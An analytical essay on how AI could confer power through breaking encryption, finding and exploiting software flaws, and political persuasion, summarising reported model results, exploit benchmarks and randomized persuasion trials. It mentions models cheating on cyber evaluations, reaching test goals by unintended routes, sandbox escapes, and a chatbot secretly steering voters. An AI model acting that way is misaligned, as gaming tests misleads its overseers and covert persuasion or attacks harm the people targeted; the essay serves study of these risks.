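A faster method may still have no practical use. OpenAI's new method for multiplying large numbers replaces a factor of log *n* in the running time with (log *n*)^0.9999999999999, by Aaronson's rough figure. For numbers with a billion billion digits, that saves less than a trillionth of the running time. The October release also contained a larger improvement in multiplying matrices, which AI systems do constantly. But engineers never adopted the previous record methods, because those methods save time only on matrices far larger than anyone uses.

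A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be limited in a different way, because attackers wouldn't need to wait for it. If an attack on a cipher worked only when the hypothesis was true, an attacker could run it and see whether it decrypted the message. Proof matters much more to defenders, who need to know that no attack will work.

### The assumptions behind encryption

Cryptanalysis, the search for ways to break ciphers, is the most direct way to gain power through mathematics. Nearly all encryption depends on problems that people believe, but have not proved, are hard. The table lists the main kinds.

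| Kind of encryption | Main use | Assumption | Would a large quantum computer break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Encrypting data once both sides share a key | Nothing works much better than trying the keys | No, if the key is long enough |
| RSA | Signatures and older ways of agreeing on a key | Finding the two large primes behind a product takes too long | Yes |
| Elliptic curves | Agreeing on a key, signatures, Bitcoin | Nobody can quickly undo a repeated operation on the points of a curve | Yes |
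| Lattices (ML-KEM and ML-DSA) | Newer replacements for RSA and elliptic curves | Finding a nearby point in a grid with hundreds of dimensions takes too long | Not by any known practical method |

Lattice methods are the main form of *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, chose ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

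Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to break these ciphers. A mathematical shortcut that worked on ordinary computers would remove the need to wait for one. It would be an example of thought replacing a machine, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

### What AI has found in ciphers

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had earlier found many errors in the code of cryptographic libraries, but these attacks were on the algorithms themselves. The more successful one was against HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as a standard. The model found a previously unknown symmetry that let a 96-core server recover a secret key in 3 hours and 42 minutes. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), this worked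 only for a small challenge version that no working system used.

The other attack was on AES, whose 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds. The model made an existing attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, which is like shortening the key by eight to ten bits. The attack still needs an impractical amount of specially chosen data and does not work on the full ten rounds.

AI is also good at finding mistakes in systems built on sound mathematics. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had agents propose and test attacks on published designs, eight of which failed, before a person reviewed the evidence. One design was meant to work like a sealed envelope, but the sender could later open it to show any message. In an electronic voting system, the agents broke the protection meant to stop voters from proving how they had voted, which could allow vote-buying.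 In each case, the flaw was in how the designers had used a hard mathematical problem, which the attacks did not break.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards, while the other three support the security of lattice methods. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a panel of cryptographers who saw the papers beforehand estimated the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Reducing that to 2¹²⁸, the number needed to try every 128-bit key, would require about 90 successive 800-fold improvements. The panel expects some improvement but considers it an open question whether a quantum computer could ever break the standards this way. Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the standards' mathematics over the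 long run.

In contrast, Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* mentions a proof by an OpenAI model that a basic lattice problem is hard to solve even approximately. But the proof covers only the worst cases, so it doesn't guarantee that the cryptographic keys people use are safe.

The most serious findings are secret. On 2 December US officials announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the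 weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

The labs did not name the affected algorithms, and outsiders don't know what an attack would cost or whether it needs a quantum computer. The affected algorithms are probably RSA and elliptic curves, since the recommended remedy is to switch to lattice methods. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that on 15 March 2027 Google Chrome will stop trusting certain elliptic-curve keys used to issue website certificates. This is consistent with a flaw in elliptic curves but doesn't confirm one. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) says the experts who know the details have apparently had to promise secrecy.

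### How long a secret break would last

If only one party could break the internet's encryption, it could read other people's messages and forge signatures to pass off malicious software as a genuine update. As with wartime codebreaking, the advantage would last only while the victims kept using the cipher. It would also end if rivals found the same flaw. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though neither has said whether they found the same ones. Both warn that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

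An AI may find a flaw in encryption much faster than the encryption can be replaced. The dates below come from the joint statement in BagheeraAltered and Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

| Organisation | Planned change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | All new purchases use quantum-resistant methods | From 1 January 2027 |
| Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates | Offers quantum-resistant certificates | February 2027 |
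| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic | Completes its switch | 2027, previously 2029 |
| Google | Completes its switch | 2029 |
| US federal government | Completes its switch | 2030, previously 2035 |

An attacker who found a flaw today and kept it secret might therefore have several years to use it against slower organisations. The opportunity is smaller against web browsers, because software updates can change them quickly. Martin reports that about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older method. An attacker has to break both to read a message. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being broken within ten years, the chance of both being broken would be one in 10,000. But the chances may not be independent if the same AI is attacking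 both, which is a reason for the panel's advice to combine methods that rest on different mathematics.

New encryption cannot protect messages that have already been copied. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now and that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A sudden break in the encryption could expose years of diplomatic and military secrets at once.

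A break in RSA or elliptic curves would not expose every encrypted message, because governments can deliver secret keys by courier and use them with AES, which depends on neither. An opponent whose other ciphers were broken would also still have its army and nuclear weapons. To control those, the attacker would have to get into the computers that people use to command them, and errors in ordinary code may be an easier way in than a mathematical flaw in the encryption.

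## Controlled tests of finding software flaws

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that makes an attack possible. An *exploit* is the code or message that carries out the attack, for example by crashing the victim's computer or giving the attacker control of it. AI systems could already find many vulnerabilities at the start of 2026, but they could rarely write working exploits until that spring.

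### Attacking a private copy

Attackers can practise on a private copy of any program they can download, such as Firefox or Linux. An attack that works on the copy will usually work on any computer that runs the same version with the same settings.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests the model's ability to find software flaws. Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container with no internet access and ask the model to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a mistake might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It repeats this until it either writes a report with a working demonstration or concludes that there is no flaw. Many copies of the model work at once, each starting from a different file so they don't all find the same mistake.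 Another copy then reviews the reports and removes the trivial ones.

Most of the flaws Anthropic looked for were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A standard tool detects these errors as the program runs, which gives the model an automatic check almost as good as the one Lean provides for proofs. When Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 were real.

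Anthropic prefers to test models on *zero-day vulnerabilities*, flaws unknown to the people who maintain the software. Because nobody had found these flaws before, a model can't be repeating a published attack from its training data, as it might with an old flaw.

### The results for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company had not trained it specifically to attack software, and attributes the model's skill at this to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

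One test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs on web pages. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts. It made five attempts at each of 50 kinds of crash, so some of the exploits used the same flaw. The test left out the browser's other defences, which an attacker would have to get past before taking over a user's computer.

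Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects with roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data from outside. Each model got one run at each entry point, and Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 never scored above 3, while Mythos Preview scored 5 on ten separate targets, all with the latest security updates. That is only about one entry point in 700, but an attacker can choose which successes to use.

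In the search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash an OpenBSD machine over the internet. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

University researchers have since built harder tests. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on two of them. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, with one of its main defences switched on. ExploitGym uses 898 known flaws in a wide range of software, with some defences switched off and a two-hour limit. The next table compares the two models on these tests and on a simulated company network.

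| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| Open-source projects: full control | 0 of about 7,000 entry points | 10 |
| ExploitBench: full control of the engine | 0 of 41 flaws | 21 |
| ExploitGym: working exploits of the intended flaw | 15 of 898 flaws | 157 |
| Simulated company network: average steps completed | 16 of 32 | 22 |

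Layered defences still stopped the model in some cases. It found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack. Its successful attacks on Linux required an ordinary account on the machine, and many combined two to four flaws. It did better against FreeBSD, another operating system. With no human help after the initial request, it wrote an exploit that let anyone on the internet take full control of certain file servers.

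The tests also suggest that attackers will need less expertise. In the evening, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for a way to take over a program remotely, and they had a working exploit the next morning.

### Flaws without an automatic check

A memory detector can't catch a *logic flaw*, such as a login page that lets people in without a password. The program runs exactly as written, so an automated check can detect the error only if somebody has specified who should get in. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many such flaws, but that they couldn't confirm these reports almost perfectly, as they could with memory errors.

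The detector doesn't show how serious a flaw is, even for a memory error. Anthropic therefore hired security experts to review 198 of the model's reports. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 per cent. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, objects that the public still doesn't know how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. The 89 per cent agreement rate doesn't measure this, because the experts saw only reports that had passed an earlier selection.

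Human review also takes time. Companies with early access to Mythos Preview and a similar OpenAI model still needed people to direct the work and validate the results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). An attacker needs less of this review than a defender, because an attacker can try the exploits and keep the ones that work, while a defender who receives a thousand reports has to sort them before changing important software.

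Researchers usually check exploit tests automatically by hiding a secret code on the target and seeing whether the model can retrieve it. But retrieving the code doesn't show how the model got in. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview retrieved it 226 times, 69 of them without using the intended flaw. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. This makes scores harder to interpret, though a real attacker wouldn't care how the model got in.

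### Simulated networks and later models

After taking over one program, an intruder attacking an organisation often still has to explore the network and move from computer to computer. AISI tests this on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker who already has a foothold needs 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

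AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. This version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so it looked as good as the first version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that some testers had used that weaker version and that several older benchmarks were too easy to show the difference. On newer benchmarks, Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

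AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time.

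AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. It warns that this lag doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview. Attempts at these tasks are also getting cheaper. The Decoder reports that a long attempt at one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 but $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

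FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, gives a model real, current software and devices with no planted flaws, and a goal such as running its own code on the target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found new flaws in a widely used database system and in an up-to-date mobile device. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category and did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

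OpenAI nevertheless decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, because with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The two assessments are compatible if a system can be well protected without being fully hardened. In a contest between major powers, though, the most heavily defended systems may matter most.

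According to Anthropic, Opus 5 became better at finding flaws but remained well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, so progress in one skill doesn't guarantee the same progress in the other. In September, the company described Mythos 5.1 as its strongest model yet for cyber work. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, its November successor, improved again at finding vulnerabilities in controlled tests.

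### What a copied target leaves out

AISI's networks have no defenders watching for intruders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. On a real network, an attacker has to stay hidden throughout. If each of the 32 steps had a 5 per cent chance of alerting a defender who stopped the attack, only about one attempt in five could finish. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests.

AI's ability to stay hidden may also improve more slowly than its ability to break in. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, the success rate at evasion rose from 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while the success rate at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85 to 100 per cent. This comparison covers only two models, but it fits the difference in feedback between the two skills. An attacker can see immediately that a program has crashed, but may not learn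 for weeks whether anyone has noticed the intrusion.

AISI's simulated networks also always have a way through, because experts built a chain of vulnerabilities into them. An attacker on a real network doesn't know whether such a chain exists, and has to spend part of the first intrusion finding out which machines are there.

Keeping source code secret gives limited protection. Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from a finished program, and Anthropic used this to find flaws in commercial browsers and operating systems. But this method requires a copy of the finished program. An attacker can buy a common phone or industrial controller to practise on, but not another country's missile-warning system. The attacker might steal the software and run it on ordinary computers, though the copy would lack the radars and communication links the real system depends on. Attackers therefore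 lose much of the advantage of cheap trials against such targets.

### The argument that defenders win in the end

The skills that help a model attack a program also help it repair one. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, after a difficult transition. They compare AI with *fuzzers*, programs that feed software millions of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a critical tool for defenders. Similarly, a company could have AI search new code for flaws and fix them before anyone else sees the program.

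Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by keeping Mythos Preview off the market. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to organisations including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with Claude Mythos, and Mozilla's Holley said "we can finally find them all", according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*.

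Repairs can lag far behind the discovery of flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. AI can help with repairs too, but when Endor Labs, a security company, asked Claude Fable 5 to fix vulnerabilities in real code without breaking anything else, the model scored 59.8 per cent for keeping the software working and only 19.0 per cent for security. Fable 5 has safeguards that restrict cyber work, which may have lowered its score.

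A repair can help attackers at first, because comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Two that Anthropic describes in detail each took less than a day and cost under $2,000, whereas a skilled person would have needed days or weeks.

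Faster exploit writing makes slow updating much more dangerous. Suppose organisations install an update at random times during the month after its release. If attackers need three weeks to write an exploit, 30 per cent of the organisations are still exposed when it is ready, compared with 97 per cent if attackers need one day.

Some systems never get the update. The company that wrote the software may have closed, or may no longer employ anyone who understands it. A factory can run the same controllers for decades, and its owners may have to stop production to change them. Carlini and colleagues advise owners of old but critical systems to plan for a serious flaw that nobody is ready to repair. The owners can disconnect such a system from the internet or restrict who can reach it, but a permanent solution may require new equipment, which defenders would have to wait for and attackers would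 not. The argument that defenders win in the end is therefore much stronger for a browser that updates itself overnight than for a power station.

It also depends on defenders having AI about as good as the attackers'. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and its maintainers' AI finds and fixes 95 of them. Most of the flaws that an attacker with the same AI could find would already be fixed. If an attacker with a much better AI had a one-in-three chance of finding each of the remaining five, the chance of finding at least one would be 87 per cent. One flaw may not be enough to get through several layers of defence, but an attacker with a large enough lead in AI could keep finding new ways in after the defenders had fixed every flaw they could find.

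Anthropic briefly had a lead of this kind. In April it knew of thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and more than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were unrepaired. It reported them to the maintainers, but a company or government that wanted power could have kept them secret. Its rivals would have had some time to catch up before the flaws ran out. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

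## Randomized trials of persuasion

Researchers measure how persuasive AI is by letting it talk to thousands of paid volunteers, since they can't copy a voter the way attackers can copy a program to practise on. In text conversations, recent AI systems change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do, but most of the effect fades within months.

### How the experiments work

In a randomized trial, researchers divide people into groups by chance, so any large difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to how the researchers treated each group. In a typical persuasion experiment, volunteers first rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a political statement. Some then chat by text with an AI system instructed to argue for one side, and others chat with a human persuader. A control group chats with an AI system about something neutral. Everyone then rates the statement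 again.

The effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings. If the control group ends at 50 and the AI group at 60, the AI shifted opinion by 10 percentage points. Some researchers instead count how many people support the statement at all, which can give quite different numbers. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 may count as a new supporter, but their rating has risen by only two points.

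To compare studies that use different scales, researchers calculate a standardized effect:

standardized effect = (average with AI − average with human persuaders) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual ratings vary. If it is 25 points, a 5-point lead for AI is a standardized effect of 0.2. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the people who talked to the AI would have ratings above the average for those who talked to a human. Hedges' *g* is a version of the standardized effect with a small correction for small samples.

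### What makes an AI system persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much different changes added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
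|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model (leading closed models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

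The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. A leader in AI might find it hard to keep a lead in persuasion, because a rival with far less compute could use the same method.

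Personal information helped surprisingly little. The models were more persuasive when they made more checkable factual claims, and each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

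Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that an AI system combining the most effective methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

### AI against trained people

These experiments did not include human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) added them in a series of experiments with 6,923 volunteers. Every group of persuaders except the ordinary panel members competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters, who chose the issues, had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

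| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
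| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 16 hours of research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The AI's lead of 4.1 points comes from the coaching experiment alone, and the equivalent lead before coaching was 6.0 points. However, the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

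The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI has discovered better arguments than people. The rules may also have increased the gap, since people couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

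These results don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. In one experiment, some participants talked with an AI that argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, while others watched a person make the case in a video of 30 to 60 seconds. The conversations raised the share of people who expressed any support by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5.

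Part of that gap may come from comparing a conversation with a short video. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had found no consistent advantage for AI in the same kind of comparison with two older Claude models. The older models typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation and the newer ones more than 600, which fits the finding about speed.

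Someone whose rivals also have AI needs a more persuasive model than theirs, and the differences between the models tested were modest. In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Chen, Kalla and Le also found that telling models to use facts, which had worked so well in the 2025 experiments, reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0 but increased Claude's and Grok's. A method that makes one model more persuasive may therefore need retesting on others.

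### Why a review found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. It combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants into an average standardized effect of *g* = 0.02 (95 per cent confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093).

This seems to conflict with AI's lead over the debaters. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, a lead of 4.6 points would be a standardized effect of 0.18, well outside the interval. But the meta-analysis covers older AI. Its search ended in May 2025, and five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the 12, people read a single fixed message instead of having a conversation, so the AI couldn't answer objections or keep adding facts.

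Even a fairly capable model can look weak at persuasion when it is tested with fixed messages. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 Americans texts on ten political issues. The texts written by GPT-4 changed opinions no more than neutral texts did (a standardized effect of −0.01).

The tasks in the meta-analysis also varied widely, from vaccination messages and propaganda to persuading people to choose a particular quiz answer. Some studies measured changes of opinion, while one asked people how effective they thought a message was. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation in the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Their analysis suggests that AI does relatively better in conversations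 than in fixed messages, but they warn that 12 results are too few to separate the effects of model, format and topic reliably.

### What a conversation costs and what it leaves out

Persuasion experiments are cheap compared with most biology experiments. Chen, Kalla and colleagues put the cost of one conversation at about $2.39 on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. At that price, the roughly 91,000 conversations in the 2025 experiments would have cost about $220,000.

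However, a single conversation teaches a persuader very little, because people differ so much. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two methods, a researcher needs roughly

16 × (standard deviation / *d*)² people per group.

If the standard deviation is 20 points after adjusting for people's first ratings, detecting a 5-point difference takes 256 people per group and costs about $1,200 in all. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 6,400 people per group and costs about $31,000. A large company could easily afford this, but progress would become much more expensive as the remaining improvements got smaller. By contrast, an AI used for hacking can often learn from a single crash that an attack has worked.

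A rating taken straight after the conversation also doesn't show whether the new belief will last. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their volunteers again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

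The effect seems to fade more slowly after the first weeks. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained after ten months. If people had lost 60 per cent of the remaining effect every month, only about 0.01 per cent would have been left. Repeated conversations might sustain a belief, but these experiments did not test that. A developer training an AI to produce beliefs that last ten months would have to wait ten months to find out whether each new version worked, however fast the AI was.

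Ratings are also an unreliable guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked volunteers to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight methods at getting signatures. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures, though with only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

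The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but got signatures mainly from people who already did. It may therefore be better at getting a movement's supporters to act than at recruiting its opponents. An AI trained to raise ratings could also get better at changing opinions without getting any better at changing what people do.

AI can still beat professionals at getting people to act. In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each volunteer a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Giving away part of a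 small bonus is also a much smaller decision than risking a career or a country.

The people an AI tries to persuade can also learn to resist. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that playing the part of a language model in training reduced people's odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent, which would lower a 50 per cent chance of giving in to 37 per cent. Opponents can also use their own AI to argue the other side, whereas each volunteer in the experiments with debaters and canvassers heard from only one persuader at a time. Finding out how a whole society adapts would take much longer than any of these experiments.

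### Practising on simulated people

An AI system could avoid much of the cost and delay of trials on people if it could practise on simulated ones. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* tests such simulations against 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond to each version of an experiment, and the researchers compared the differences between its answers with the real effects. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. A persuader could use such predictions to discard weak messages before trying the rest on people.

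Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple statistical methods did, but their errors in predicting the messages' effects were twice as large. Giving the models examples of similar people's answers made the simulated answers more realistic but usually made the predicted effects less accurate.

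The errors were largest for people's actions. The correlation between belief about climate change and action was only 0.11 among real people but 0.39 in one model's simulations, so the simulated people acted on their beliefs more consistently. A persuader that practised on them could therefore learn to change beliefs and wrongly expect action to follow.

Models also have trouble simulating particular individuals. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 British volunteers who had read Reddit comments. When the researchers gave the models each person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias. Without it, all six failed, even with the person's age, personality and other characteristics. The simulated people also changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by less,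 and the models could not predict which comments people would find convincing.

Such errors can grow over a long conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), volunteers reported their opinion after every message. About half hardly changed their opinion, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. Ordinary language models simulating people did not reproduce these patterns, and the choice of simulator changed which AI persuader performed best. Moore and colleagues built a better simulator that tracks several related beliefs and updates them after each message. It scored about as high as real people for human likeness, but the judge was another language model.

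*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that a persuader trained on simulated people also worked on simulators not used in its training. This shows that it had learned more than the quirks of one simulator, but different language models may make the same mistakes about people. For now, simulation can speed up the search for promising messages, but confirming that they work requires tests on real people.

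### Deciding an election

A campaign has to reach voters before it can persuade them. To a first approximation, the change in a policy's or candidate's support is

share of voters who have the conversation × average effect of a conversation.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues tested how many people would talk to a chatbot by running advertisements on Meta that offered a dollar to do so. Of 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (about 0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages. The researchers assumed that each conversation would have a lasting effect of 5 percentage points. On that assumption, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win over about 57,000 of them, or 0.04 per cent. That could decide an extremely close election, but few others. If half of all voters had the conversation, support would rise by 2.5 points, which could decide many elections.

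They also estimated that persuading one person costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a video advertisement. These estimates assume that a chatbot works as well in real life as in an experiment, but that a video works only 1 per cent as well. The median estimate for videos from the experts they consulted was 14 per cent, which would reduce the video's cost to about $7 per person persuaded. So the experiments do not show that chatbots are a cheaper way to win votes.

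The most persuasive conversations are also demanding. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues point out that people may not choose to have long political discussions full of facts unless they are paid, and call this a critical bottleneck. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. A more intelligent AI wouldn't give voters more free time, though it might hold conversations that people enjoy enough to continue.

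A company would reach voters more easily if they already used its chatbot for other things. It could also have the chatbot refuse to argue for the company's opponents, so controlling the chatbot voters use might bring more power than having a slightly more persuasive one. But the experiments measured open arguments about a single issue. They don't show how well a chatbot could secretly influence votes over months, or how long it could do so before somebody noticed.

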